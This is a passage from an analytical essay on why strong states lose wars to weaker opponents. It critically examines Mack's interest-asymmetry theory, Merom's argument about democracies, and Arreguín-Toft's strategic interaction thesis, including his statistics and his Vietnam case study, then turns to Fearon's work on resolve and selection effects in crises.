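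Occupation also united the Algerians less than Mack's argument suggests. The FLN told Muslims to boycott referendums in 1958 and 1961, but large numbers voted anyway. Its feud with a rival nationalist movement killed most of the roughly 4,000 Algerians who died in violence in France itself. But the FLN was united enough to survive, which may have been all it needed.

The French stakes are harder to assess. France was never in danger of invasion, so in Mack's terms its war was limited. But leading politicians from almost every party regarded Algeria as vital, and Mollet said that France would be nothing without it. Army officers who had lost Indochina were determined not to lose again. The French disagreed about what they had at stake, and the prevailing view changed between 1954 and 1962. Most of the political class called the war essential in 1954, so an analyst trying to measure French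 interests then could easily have predicted that France would stay.

### Mack's qualifications

Mack thought his explanation applied to dictatorships as well as democracies, although in several of the best-known cases the stronger side that gave up was a democracy. He accepted that a dictatorship can ban protest, hide its losses and keep reporters away. But he held that any government has to share out scarce resources, and that under a closed regime the argument over the war takes place within the ruling elite.

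Mack's test case was Portugal, a dictatorship fighting nationalists in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. He observed that younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community and knew that Portugal would have to end the wars to get them. But Portugal had stronger reasons to stay in its African colonies than Britain or France had in theirs. British and French firms could keep trading and investing after independence, whereas foreign capital increasingly dominated business in the Portuguese territories, so Portugal would lose most of the benefits of its colonies if it gave up political control.

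After he had finished the article, a coup overthrew the regime in the spring of 1974, and he added a note that the new government no longer insisted on keeping the territories within the Portuguese nation. This strongly supports his view that dictatorships face the pressure too. However, he expected it to come from modernising technocrats within the elite, and the break came from the army instead.

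Mack's second qualification concerned settlers. People who have built their lives in a colony may lose everything if it becomes independent, so they resist withdrawal much more fiercely than the government at home does. If they break away and govern themselves, as white Rhodesians did, the conflict becomes symmetric because both sides are fighting for survival, and the political limits on force largely disappear. Mack therefore expected nationalists to find settler regimes harder to defeat than the far more powerful imperial governments.

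In Mozambique, though, the threat of a settler breakaway faded when large numbers of whites left for Portugal and South Africa. Settlers seem to fight as if for survival only when they have nowhere acceptable to go.

Mack's theory leaves out pressure from outside powers, such as the American threat that swayed the Dutch in Indonesia. Britain faced little such pressure when it suppressed the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya. The omission may not matter much for Algeria, because by Merom's account the United States disliked the war there but would not confront France, an ally it needed in Europe.

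Mack also doubted that statistics could test his argument. There were too few asymmetric wars for the usual significance tests, and researchers had enlarged their samples by adding wars between equals. He thought this hid the effect they were looking for. If foreign wars unite a country whose survival is at stake but divide one whose survival isn't, a study that pools the two kinds may find no relationship between war and unity. Researchers could instead follow a single war through many points in time, but he thought such work had so far produced very modest results.

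Larisa Deriglazova tested the theory again in 2014, using two databases of international conflicts. According to a review of her book *Great Powers, Small Wars* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, her figures support the idea that domestic pressures wear down a great power's political will. The reviewer was less convinced by her case studies, which compare the many colonial wars of a declining Britain with a single war in Iraq that the United States fought at the height of its power. Her version of the theory also includes international pressure as a limit on a great power's aims and methods, so evidence for it does not fully support Mack's.

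Mack's evidence has a gap. He reports that the war was deeply divisive in every case where the insurgents won, but to know how much the division mattered, we also need to look at divisive wars that the stronger country won. Britain won the South African War of 1899–1902, for example, despite the opposition at home that Mack mentions. So division at home can't be enough to cause this kind of defeat, though it may be necessary.

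The qualifications make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If the stronger side wins quickly, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, a defender of the theory can say that the resistance didn't survive long enough for the mechanism to start. If the stronger side stays for decades, the defender can point to settlers or unusually strong interests. In 1974 Mack thought British withdrawal from Northern Ireland was a question of when and how, but Britain is still there. His remarks about the Protestant majority, whom he compared to settlers, could explain this, but he had already taken them into account when he made the forecast. He sometimes wrote that the toll of a long war would "inevitably" produce widespread opposition, and elsewhere, more defensibly, that he was offering a framework for research and no automatic answers.

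### Do only democracies lose this way?

Merom credits Mack with inspiring many of his ideas but reaches a narrower conclusion. He argues that democracies lose long wars against insurgents because they can't bring themselves to be brutal enough to win, and that other kinds of state seldom lose for this reason.

His argument starts from a trade-off between losses among a state's own soldiers and the harm those soldiers do to others. A state at war needs its public to tolerate both, and the less the public accepts of one, the more it must accept of the other. A government can save soldiers' lives by using heavier, less discriminate firepower, but reports of dead civilians then turn people against the war on moral grounds. If it restrains its army, more soldiers die and people come to think the war isn't worth the losses.

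The state loses the war over this trade-off when three conditions hold. It must depend on society to fight the war, mainly for conscripts and reservists. A gap must open between what the state demands and what an educated, liberal minority will accept. And that minority must have the political means to influence policy. If the government tries to close the gap by censoring or deceiving the public, its critics can present the war as a threat to democracy. Merom finds this sequence in France during the Algerian war and in Israel after its 1982 invasion of Lebanon.

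The dependence on conscripts helps explain why small interventions avoid the problem. Crooked Timber's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2004), a discussion of the book, cites the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 as an example. A government can fight on that scale with spare capacity in its professional forces and no special funding, and the operation is usually over before opposition forms.

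Merom differs from Mack on whether the weaker side's stakes explain the outcome. Conquered peoples in earlier centuries often faced enslavement or extermination, so they had even more at stake than the Algerians, yet they usually lost. Tibetans and Kurds have suffered at least as much as the peoples who won independence, and Merom doesn't think a lack of courage could explain their failure. He infers that motivation is necessary to keep a war going, but that the stronger state's political structure decides how it ends.

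The objection is strong against anyone who thinks that caring more is enough to win, but weaker against Mack, who held that insurgents must also survive. He would probably say that most nineteenth-century resistance collapsed because it met modern armies in open battle, before any opposition could grow in Europe. Merom and Mack disagree more directly about whether brutality works. Merom treats it as how strong states have usually won, whereas Mack thought that French repression had created much of the resistance it was meant to crush. Algeria partly supports both views, since French violence helped the FLN grow in the first years and nearly destroyed it later.

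Another account blames leaders who bypass democratic procedures. Tocqueville 21's *How to Lose a War* reviews a book in which the scholar Baranets attributes the American defeat in Vietnam and the Israeli defeat in Lebanon to "circumvention", a large gap between a government's real war aims and the ones it announces. On this view, the problem was too little democracy, since an open debate beforehand might have kept both countries out of wars that their publics would not support.

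These cases can't show that democracies do worse than dictatorships, because the stronger side in every one was a democracy. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents*, makes the same criticism of the whole literature. He adds that democracies typically fight insurgents abroad, as occupiers in wars of choice, while most autocracies face rebellions at home. Simply comparing their records would therefore confuse the effect of democracy with the effect of being a foreign occupier, who can withdraw.

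Lyall assembled data on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and used matching to compare democracies with autocracies in similar circumstances. He found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war. According to an article in War on the Rocks, authoritarian states have almost as good a record against insurgencies as democracies, and Russia suppressed the vast majority of the more than twenty insurgencies it faced in a century.

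Lyall's result counts heavily against the general claim that democracies are bad at these wars. It is less decisive against Merom, whose argument covers only long wars that require a large mobilisation and don't threaten the public's survival. An average over two centuries of insurgencies could miss an effect confined to a few dozen of them. A selection effect may also distort the result. If democracies treat their own citizens better, they may face fewer rebellions at home, and the ones that do break out may be unusually persistent.

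This evidence fits Mack's account better than Merom's. Mack had argued that opposition arises when a country fights a war it doesn't need to win, and that the country's political system affects the form the opposition takes. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson found that states were more likely to lose to insurgents when they were foreign occupiers, as Mack would expect. They also found that states were more likely to lose when the insurgents had outside support and when the state's army was heavily mechanised.

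States routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century and increasingly failed to in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson attribute this reversal, which puzzled Mack, mainly to mechanisation rather than to democracy or interest asymmetry. The finding about foreign occupiers is consistent with Mack's mechanism, but it would look much the same if occupiers cared a great deal and lost because they knew too little about the country. Occupiers often don't speak the language, for instance, and have trouble telling insurgents from everyone else.

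## Ivan Arreguín-Toft: how opposing strategies decide the outcome

Arreguín-Toft argues that strong states usually beat weak ones but tend to lose when their strategy doesn't suit the enemy. He calls this the strategic interaction thesis and set it out in a 2001 article and a 2005 book that share a title. He offered it as an improvement on Mack's theory, which he considered the only strong general explanation until then.

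### Where he disagrees with Mack

Arreguín-Toft first objects to Mack's inference that a stronger state has less at stake. A state that sees itself as leader of the free world may conclude that it would lose that position if it let a distant ally fall, even though the ally's defeat would do it almost no material harm. A government's resolve can also grow after it joins a war, as he thinks happened to the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and the United States in Vietnam.

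This is a good objection to inferring states' interests from the size of their populations and armies. It does less damage to the rest of Mack's account, because a strong state can have a lot at stake while the weaker side has even more. Vietnam is also a problem for Arreguín-Toft. American leaders came to treat South Vietnam as close to vital, and the United States left anyway because its public had turned against the war. The leaders' view of the stakes didn't determine how much the country would bear, which is hard to square with Arreguín-Toft's decision to treat interest and resolve as interchangeable.

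Arreguín-Toft also objects that Mack's mechanism needs time to work, but interest asymmetry does not explain why some of these wars end quickly and others drag on. Mack's explanation was guerrilla warfare. Arreguín-Toft answers that not all weak states fight as guerrillas, and that strong states have defeated some guerrillas quickly. Mack did leave this gap, but he did so knowingly, since his theory starts with insurgents who have already survived.

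The last objection is that Mack's theory doesn't explain change over time. If the gap in power fixes each side's interests, and those interests decide the outcome, wars with a similar gap should turn out much the same in any period. Yet the weaker side did far better after 1950 than in the early nineteenth century. This refutes Mack only if nothing apart from the power gap affects political vulnerability. He could reply that mass newspapers, wider voting rights and nationalism made strong countries less patient or weak peoples more united. But an analyst would then need to know far more than the balance of power, and Mack's theory would lose much of its simplicity.

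### Four strategies and their pairings

For simplicity, Arreguín-Toft assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, although the weak side started at least eleven of the wars he studied. He gives each side two possible strategies.

A direct attack uses armed forces to capture or destroy the enemy's forces and so gain control of what the enemy values. Typically an army advances on a capital, a bridge or a fort, and the defenders try to stop it. Direct defence uses armed forces to defeat such an attack by crippling the attacking army. It can begin with a first strike, and Arreguín-Toft counts Japan's 1941 raid on Pearl Harbor as an example.

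Barbarism is the systematic violation of the laws of war for a military or political purpose. Arreguín-Toft includes the use of banned weapons, but he mainly means the murder, rape and torture of noncombatants, concentration camps, and the bombing of targets with no military value. Guerrilla warfare means organising part of a society to impose losses on the enemy through fighters who avoid direct confrontation. The enemy loses soldiers, supplies, peace of mind and, above all, time. Guerrillas need a safe place to retreat to, such as mountains or a friendly neighbour's territory, and a population that will supply them with food, information and new fighters.

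Arreguín-Toft classes direct attack and direct defence as direct approaches, which target the opponent's capacity to fight, and barbarism and guerrilla warfare as indirect approaches, which target its will to fight. He argues that the strong side wins when both sides use the same approach and loses when their approaches differ.

| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
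| **Strong side attacks directly** | Strong side should win quickly | Weak side should win a long war |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side should win a long war | Strong side should win |

When two regular armies meet, both sides agree on what it means to lose a major battle or a capital, so the stronger side's greater resources directly decide the result. Guerrillas avoid the kind of battle a regular army is built for. The army has to search for fighters who look like everyone else, and it kills bystanders in the process, which brings more people into the resistance.

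Bombing or blockading a state that defends itself directly is also slow because it tries to influence leaders by making civilians suffer, which tends to make the civilians more determined. Arreguín-Toft cites the German bombing of London, which stiffened British resolve. But he expects barbarism to succeed militarily against guerrillas, because it can destroy their hiding places and the people they depend on.

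That expectation exposes a problem in the scheme. He defines an indirect approach as one that attacks the enemy's will to fight, but he says barbarism succeeds against guerrillas by destroying their capacity to fight. If so, the two sides' approaches don't really match. Each of the four predictions may still be correct, but they seem to rest on separate reasons, and the rule about matching approaches is more a way of remembering them than an explanation.

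Guerrilla warfare also requires great sacrifice, because guerrillas can't hold particular places and must leave their farms, families and religious sites in the enemy's hands. After its defeat at Sedan in 1870, France had the terrain and popular support for a guerrilla war against the Prussians and considered one, but it surrendered when they threatened Paris. A side with a lot to lose has more reason to resist, but it may be less willing to resist in the way that gives it the best chance. Guerrillas also depend on some restraint from the enemy. If the enemy wants to destroy the population, the losses can become too great for the guerrillas to continue.

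The pairing of strategies affects the outcome through how long the war lasts. When one side has an overwhelming advantage, everyone expects it to win quickly. If it doesn't, its leaders can escalate, which makes the war more expensive, or hold back and look increasingly incompetent. Opposition grows at home in either case, and the political vulnerability Mack described then pushes them to end the war without winning. Some leaders try to save their own soldiers' lives by turning to barbarism, which may provoke more opposition or bring in an outside power.

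### The statistical test

Arreguín-Toft tested the thesis on 197 wars, taken mainly from the Correlates of War, a standard database. He included a war if the strong side was at least ten times as powerful as the weak side, or five times after he halved the strong side's total. He read the history of each war, assigned it one of the four pairings, and then grouped these as same-approach or opposite-approach. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side.

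Strong actors won 76 percent of the same-approach wars, and weak actors won 63 percent of the opposite-approach wars. If the pairing of strategies had nothing to do with the outcome, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average, and opposite-approach wars lasted 4.86 years. Outside help doesn't seem to explain the result, because weak actors that received none were still three times as likely to win when the approaches differed as when they matched.

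The association looks real, but only 22 of the 173 wars with a known pairing had opposite approaches. These counts come from the 2005 book, as reproduced in Adrien Schu's critical review, *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (French Ministry of Defence, 2013). With so few cases, the weak side's true chance of winning a war with opposite approaches could be anywhere from about 43 to 80 percent, by the usual statistical standard.

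The thesis also improves our ability to predict winners less than the percentages suggest. By the book's figures, always predicting a win for the stronger side would have been right in 124 of the 173 wars, and Arreguín-Toft's rule would have been right in 130. The weak side won 49 wars, but in 35 of them the two sides had used the same approach, and in that situation the rule predicts a win for the stronger side. So the rule is wrong about most of the cases that made the subject puzzling.

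These exceptions include the famous French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, which his 2001 list classes as same-approach wars. Others are upsets only by his measure of power, which multiplies population by troops. He lists the Second Opium War of 1856–60 as a loss for the strong side. Britain and France won that war, so the strong side must have been China. His measure made China look much stronger than two European states with much better ships and guns. The list also counts Japan's defeat of China in 1894–95 as a loss for the strong side. We can learn little from such wars about whether determination makes up for weakness.

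The figures on duration support only half of the proposed mechanism. Opposite-approach wars last longer, but that could be because both sides are determined, and the length may not cause the strong side's defeat. The weak side has also won very short wars. In 1967 Israel, the weaker side by this measure, used a direct strategy to defeat its neighbours in six days, before any country's public could tire of the war.

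### Why weak states win more often than they used to

In the 2005 book, Arreguín-Toft reports that weak actors won 11.8 percent of these wars between 1800 and 1849, 20.5 percent between 1850 and 1899, 34.9 percent between 1900 and 1949, and 51.2 percent between 1950 and 1999. He holds that a good theory should explain this rise as well as individual upsets.

His own explanation is imitation. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, had argued that competing states come to resemble one another because they copy what works. Arreguín-Toft adds that this copying happens region by region. After the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built mechanised armies suited to a war in Europe, while insurgents in Algeria, Indochina, Cuba and Malaya followed the guerrilla model that had brought Mao to power in China. As these armies fought guerrillas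 more often, strong states should have lost more often.

The share of wars with opposite approaches did rise, from 5.9 percent in the first half-century to 22.2 percent in the last. A rough calculation, which Arreguín-Toft didn't make, suggests that this change was far too small to produce the trend. Suppose weak actors always win 24 percent of same-approach wars and 63 percent of opposite-approach wars. They would then win about 26 percent of all wars when 5.9 percent have opposite approaches (0.941 × 24 + 0.059 × 63), and about 33 percent when 22.2 percent do. The spread of opposite approaches would therefore account for six or seven percentage points of a rise of more than 39.

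This calculation assumes that the odds within each group stayed the same for two centuries. It also treats the wars with no recorded strategies as if they resembled the rest, and it combines shares from the 2001 article with victories from the book, whose lists of wars differ slightly. Those odds clearly changed, as we can see by grouping the wars in the 2001 list by the year they began.

| Period | Weak-actor victories, all wars (2005 book) | Share of wars with opposite approaches (2001 article) | Weak side won or drew, same approach (2001 list) | Weak side won or drew, opposite approaches (2001 list) |
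|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 2 of 30 | 2 of 2 |
| 1850–99 | 20.5% | 10.1% | 11 of 62 | 3 of 7 |
| 1900–49 | 34.9% | 16.1% | 10 of 25 | 2 of 5 |
| From 1950 | 51.2% | 22.2% | 12 of 30 | 7 of 8 |

Most of the rise in weak actors' success came from wars in which both sides used the same approach. If the share of opposite-approach wars stays at 5.9 percent and only the weak side's success rate in same-approach wars changes, its overall success rate still rises from about 10 percent to about 41 percent. Schu, in the French Ministry of Defence review, found the same pattern in the book's data, where weak actors' success in same-approach wars rose from 7 percent in 1800–49 to 32 percent in 1950–2003. He concluded that some other factor must explain the trend, and the calculation above supports that conclusion.

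Several changes could have improved the weak side's chances whatever the pairing of strategies. The book's rival explanations include the spread of modern weapons, the growth of nationalism and the declining number of authoritarian great powers, though Arreguín-Toft finds problems with the last of these. Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. The mix of wars may also have changed. The twelve same-approach successes for weak states since 1950 include the Korean War and the 1965 war between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, both of which ended without a clear winner. Strong states may have become more likely to stop short of victory under pressure from outside powers, and the coding would record that as a win for the weak side.

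Schu also asks why only the weak should learn from experience, since strong states could copy successful methods too. Arreguín-Toft's partial answer is that an army can't easily use troops, equipment and training meant for one kind of war in another, and that the superpowers had good reason to prepare for the war in Europe that they feared most. This explains why they adapted slowly, but not why they also did worse when they used the approach that was supposed to favour them.

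Arreguín-Toft's objection that Mack can't explain the trend therefore also applies to his own theory, which predicts only a small trend, while Mack's predicts none.

### Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft tested his own theory in more detail on the American war in Vietnam because he considered it the strongest case for Mack's theory. He divided the fighting between 1965 and 1973 into four overlapping contests.

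The United States bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 until just before the presidential election of November 1968. In this campaign, called Rolling Thunder, it tried to hurt the North until it stopped supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North defended itself directly with fighter aircraft, radar and missiles. Arreguín-Toft classes the bombing as barbarism because it continued after McNamara's reports had put the military value of the destroyed targets at zero. The North Vietnamese feared and hated the raids but never considered changing their aims in response, so he counts the campaign as an American defeat.

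Regular units also fought pitched battles in the South, such as the one at Ia Drang in late 1965, and the Americans won these overwhelmingly. After studying the battles, the North's leaders concluded that American firepower would destroy their large units unless the two forces were badly mismatched. Their troops began to fight at such close range that the Americans couldn't use artillery or aircraft, and the North moved more of its resources into the guerrilla war.

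The US Army first went after the Vietcong guerrillas with search-and-destroy missions, in which regular units looked for concentrations of fighters and attacked them. These units relied on artillery and air strikes that killed many civilians. The balance slowly shifted towards the Vietcong, as the thesis predicts for a direct attack on guerrillas. The Marines did better in the northern mountains by stationing platoons alongside village militias. But this method took a long time, and its success drew attention to the South Vietnamese government's failure to protect its own people.

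The remaining contest set guerrilla warfare against two programs that Arreguín-Toft classifies as mild barbarism because they deliberately targeted noncombatants. Under the Strategic Hamlets program, officials forced villagers to move to fortified settlements. Many of those officials stole the funds, and villagers who had lost their homes turned to the Vietcong. The Phoenix program tracked down and killed Vietcong leaders. Nguyen Co Thach, who later became Vietnam's foreign minister, admitted that it had wiped out many Vietcong bases. Arreguín-Toft counts this contest as an American win overall.

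The theory fits all four contests but doesn't explain how the war ended. Arreguín-Toft himself says that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. The war went on for four more years, and the United States withdrew because the public had turned against a war that its leaders had said would be short. Schu argues in the French Ministry of Defence review that this concession undermines the thesis, because each side's will to continue decided the war. He seems right about how it ended. Arreguín-Toft can still say that the public would probably have tolerated a war that was over by 1966, and that the pairing of strategies explains why it lasted long enough for resolve to decide who stopped first.

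He also disputes where the North's resolve came from. Mack derived it from the North's position as a weak state fighting for survival, whereas Arreguín-Toft attributes it to nationalism and a desire to avenge the bombing. If he is right, the stronger side's strategy helped create the resolve that outlasted it, and nobody could have predicted that resolve from the two countries' populations and armies.

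### Assigning strategies after the fact

Reducing a war to a single pairing takes a lot of judgment. In 39 of the 173 wars, the two sides' strategies formed more than one pairing. Arreguín-Toft used the last pairing if they came in sequence, and the one he judged most important if they overlapped. He says this makes the test harder for his thesis, because strong states can adapt more easily and the method leaves out their earlier failures. But a strong state that failed with a direct attack on guerrillas, switched to barbarism and then won would count as a same-approach victory, which supports the thesis.

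Vietnam shows how much can depend on these choices. The war had two contests of each type. In a note in the 2001 article, Arreguín-Toft says he coded it as opposite-approach, but the list at the end has it as same-approach. One war makes little difference to the totals, but if the best-documented case can be coded either way, the coding of obscure colonial wars can't be very reliable. The number of contests is also debatable. The historian Lewis Sorley sees another phase after 1968, when a new American commander changed strategy. Arreguín-Toft leaves it out, partly because the North's heavy losses that year would have made any strategy look effective.

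If Arreguín-Toft counts each contest within a war separately, weak actors win 78.4 percent of those in which the two sides use opposite approaches and 23.1 percent of the others. This result is stronger than the one for whole wars, but it depends even more on how the analyst divides the fighting into separate cases.

Arreguín-Toft's definition of barbarism depends partly on the outcome. A bombing campaign can count as barbarism if the strong side kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing was working. A successful campaign would not meet that condition, so he might class it as a direct attack instead. His finding that indirect attacks fail against direct defence may therefore result partly from how he coded the cases.

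Arreguín-Toft seems to have changed his mind about which strategies are indirect. A comment signed with his name, under Richardson's *Book Review* (2011) in the Small Wars Journal, names "conciliation", or winning people over, as the other major indirect strategy and cites the Marines' village program in Vietnam as an example. In 2001 he had treated conciliation as a way of ending wars rather than winning them, and had discussed the Marines' program under direct attacks on guerrillas. Under the new definition, the program becomes an example of matching approaches. This change makes the theory more humane, since a strong state could match guerrillas without attacking civilians, but his statistical test hadn't included conciliation.

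A government choosing whether to fight also needs to know the enemy's future strategy, which is a further problem. According to the publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's book, the theory explains the American victory in Afghanistan in 2002, which took only a few months. By 2021 the war had become the defeat that *Are We at War?* describes. The theory can explain both results if we treat the early months as a fight between regular forces and the later years as a guerrilla war. But anyone using it in 2002 would have had to foresee that the Taliban would return as guerrillas.

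### Strategy and resolve

The hardest criticism to answer is that both sides choose their strategies partly according to how determined they are. Guerrilla warfare suits people who are prepared to leave their homes under enemy control for years, so the movements that adopt it and keep it up are probably more determined than average. They might win more often for that reason, even if the strategy made no difference. Resolve can also affect the strong side's choice, since a government with little interest in a war is less likely to use the slow, careful methods that might defeat guerrillas.

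To separate the two effects, we would need to compare equally determined opponents who used different strategies. In the comment under Richardson's review, Arreguín-Toft describes an experiment of roughly this kind, which he left out of the book. He used an American football video game, where the number of players on each side is fixed, and ran sets of 100 plays that differed only in the pairing of offensive and defensive tactics. The pairing had a statistically significant effect on the results. But he assigned the tactics himself, whereas governments and rebels choose theirs with some idea of how much each side will endure.

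Arreguín-Toft writes that his theory "subsumes" Mack's by identifying when political vulnerability matters. He says it matters only when there is an unexpected delay between sending in troops and winning. This is a useful addition because Mack had said that wars become divisive when victory is slow but had not explained in general what makes it slow. The theory also implies that a government that warns its public to expect a long war should be able to fight for longer, and Arreguín-Toft recommends that the United States give such warnings.

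Still, Arreguín-Toft goes too far in claiming to have absorbed Mack's theory. He lists Algeria as a war in which the approaches matched, so by his rule France should have won. He blames the defeat on the backlash against French torture and argues that barbarism in general "sacrifices victory in peace for victory in war." That may well be true, but it means a strong state can choose the matching strategy and still lose because of politics at home. Mack's theory explains that kind of defeat better than the rule about opposing strategies, which doesn't cover it.

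## Whether resolve can be measured apart from who won

Mack can explain why France left Algeria, but the explanation would have been much harder to give in 1954, when most French politicians called the war essential. Anyone who says France lost because it cared less has to show how someone could have known this before 1962.

According to the circularity objection, resolve often can't be measured apart from who won. If victory is our only evidence that the winner was more resolved, then "resolve" is another word for winning and explains nothing. Such an explanation would also fit any outcome: if the FLN had collapsed in 1960, we would have concluded by the same reasoning that France had the greater resolve.

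Resolve may still matter. But to find out whether it does, an analyst needs a measure that someone could calculate without knowing who won.

### Measures that don't depend on the result

One way to measure resolve without knowing who won is to assess each state's stakes before the dispute starts. An analyst can check whether the disputed territory borders the state, how far the state would have to send its troops, whether it has allies or trade there, and whether giving in would bring down its government. But stakes are only one source of resolve, and these measures of them are crude. Algeria was legally part of France and much closer to it than Indochina was, yet France fought for about eight years in each before leaving.

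Another approach is to count the losses a side accepts. The abstract of Kertzer's talk at UC Santa Barbara contrasts France, which stayed in the First World War after nearly a third of a million of its soldiers were killed, wounded or missing at Verdun alone, with the United States, which halted its operations in Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in the Battle of Mogadishu.

A side's losses show the limit of what it will bear only if it gives up. The FLN bore the losses it suffered in Algeria, for example, but it might have borne twice as many or been close to giving up. Losses also depend on the enemy's weapons, so a weak side usually suffers more than a strong one. An analyst who takes its higher death toll as proof of greater resolve is partly measuring the power gap a second time.

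Kertzer tried to measure resolve from its sources instead. In a study of great powers' military interventions between 1946 and 2003, summarised in slides by Kertzer (2019), he measured features of each situation separately from characteristics of the actors. He then estimated how the two combined using a Boolean model, which can represent conditions that work only together. The results supported his view that resolve depends on both, and the actors' characteristics were especially important. Resolve also mattered when he measured it independently of the outcome he was using it to explain.

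This study is the most direct answer to the circularity objection, and it supports the claim that resolve is a real cause. But it is about great powers, so it bears on how long the stronger side will stay in a war. It doesn't show that a weaker opponent's greater devotion drives the stronger side out.

Psychologists use the traits Kertzer studied to explain differences in willpower, so researchers can also examine them in individuals. An experimenter can measure people's patience and attitude to risk, describe the same war to all of them, and see who wants to stop first as the losses grow. The war is imaginary and nobody wins it, so knowing who won can't bias the measure of resolve. But the participants lose nothing by holding out, and a government's decision depends on many people who disagree.

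Experiments can also test whether resolve changes during a dispute. *Coercion and Provocation*, a paper built on survey experiments, examines whether threats and force can make a target more resolved, even though the higher expected losses should make it less so. It also considers the alternative that observers misjudged the target's resolve. If provocation is real, a measure of resolve taken before the fighting will be too low for a country that the stronger side then bombs. Arreguín-Toft's account of North Vietnam would be an example.

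### The crises that never happen

Even an accurate measure of stakes can give the wrong answer if the analyst looks only at disputes that took place. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) shows this with crises in which a challenger threatens a small state and a defender threatens the challenger in return.

In his model, the challenger first decides whether to make a threat. The defender can give way or respond, for instance by mobilising troops. Once it has responded, backing down would hurt it politically at home. The challenger then presses on or retreats, and if it presses on, the defender must fight or concede. Each side knows its own willingness to fight but has only a rough idea of the other's.

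A challenger that can see beforehand that a defender cares a lot about protecting a small state will usually leave that state alone. The few that challenge anyway are mostly prepared for war, so the defender's threat seldom stops them. When the defender's interest is in doubt, less determined challengers also come forward, and many back down once the defender shows it is serious.

Suppose, for example, that 100 states would like to take land from a defender's ally. Ten would fight for it, and 90 would back down if they met resistance. If everyone knows that the ally is vital to the defender, only the ten committed states challenge the defender, and all ten ignore its threat. If the defender's interest is doubtful, all 100 challenge it. The defender resists half of them at random, and 45 of those 50 back down.

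The vital ally avoided both war and loss in 90 cases out of 100, and the doubtful one in only 45. But a researcher who studied only the crises in which the defender resisted would conclude that the defender's threats never work for a vital ally and work 90 percent of the time for a doubtful one. This is because caring more about the vital ally protected it by preventing crises, and the researcher's data include only the crises that were not prevented.

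Fearon tested the idea on 58 crises since 1885 that the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected. Huth had tried six measures of the two sides' interests that were available before each crisis and found that none had a statistically significant effect on the outcome. Interests could still matter despite this result. Fearon predicted that if challengers take known interests into account, anything that makes a defender more likely to fight should also make its threats more likely to fail.

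| Defender's tie to the small state | Correlation with the defender fighting when the challenger pressed on (24 crises) | Correlation with the challenger backing down (58 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Close by or sharing a border | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Military alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Share of the defender's trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Share of arms supplied | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The sign reverses for three of the four measures, including arms supplies. Oddly, defenders that had sent more arms were less likely to fight, perhaps because they had used arms as an easy substitute for a real commitment. Trade is the exception, which Fearon calls an anomaly that may mean challengers overlooked useful evidence.

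The pattern weakly supports the selection argument. Closeness and trade each account for about a fifth of the variation in whether defenders fought. Any one of the correlations in the last column could be due to chance. When Fearon adds other variables, the effect of alliances becomes statistically significant, but he is then estimating nine effects from 58 crises. His estimate would mean that an alliance multiplies the odds of failure by more than 1,400, which is hard to believe.

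The same reasoning changes how we should interpret military power. Major powers' threats stopped minor challengers in 18 of 20 crises, while threats worked in 16 of the other 38. (The article gives the second group as 34, but the total of 58 and its test statistic both require 38.) Fearon objects to the obvious explanation, that the weak challengers gave way to superior force, because they must have known about that force before they started. He thinks minor powers mostly made challenges where the major power's interest was in doubt. Iraq, for example, threatened Kuwait in 1961, shortly after Britain had negotiated Kuwait's independence.

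The pattern is similar for nuclear weapons. After 1945, defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 crises, and those without them in 2 of 9. Yet Fearon found at most two crises in which a nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger to retreat. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders bordered the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others. Challengers seem to have avoided threatening nuclear states' most important interests, so the crises that occurred were easier for those states to win.

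Signs of a defender's resolve that emerge during a crisis should be associated with success, because the challenger couldn't have considered them when deciding whether to start. Consistent with this, Huth found that defenders did better when they matched the challenger's military moves and when their diplomacy was firm but flexible. Fearon says Zeev Maoz's 1983 study of resolve and capabilities found similar results in different data, covering interstate disputes from 1816 to 1976.

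Maoz's work therefore supports the resolve explanation, at least when resolve is measured by how states behave in a dispute. But this evidence is still partly open to the circularity objection. A state that expects to prevail has more reason to act firmly, so firmness may be a sign of coming success as well as a cause of it. A government also can't use this measure while it is still deciding whether to start a dispute.

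Fearon found no clear evidence that it mattered whether the defender had previously bullied the same challenger, held firm or caved in. A previous crisis between the two did seem to matter. He reports that threats failed in 18 of 40 crises between states that had been in one before, and in 2 of 18 between states that had not. These counts leave out four of the 24 failures he uses elsewhere, so the true gap could be noticeably smaller or larger. He again attributes the gap to selection, since a state that challenges an opponent known to resist is probably prepared for a fight.

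Only one of these 58 crises, the 1911 dispute between Italy and Turkey, involved a major power challenging a minor defender. The crises show how selection can hide the effect of caring more, but we can't use them to estimate how often a weak state gets its way against a strong one.

Studies of wars between unequal opponents are open to the same selection effect. Fearon (2002) points out that it can arise whenever the people whose choices produce a historical case also influence its outcome. A strong state may decide not to attack a small country that would obviously resist for decades. That is a success for resolve, but it doesn't appear in a list of wars. Nor do the small countries that care less and may give in without fighting.

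These omissions work in opposite directions. Leaving out the wars that resolve prevented makes resolve look less useful than it is. But because states that yielded at once are also left out, the weak sides that remain are probably more determined than weak states in general, so Arreguín-Toft's figure of nearly 30 percent may be too optimistic for a typical weak state. A list of wars can't show which omission is larger.

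### Why weak states refuse strong ones

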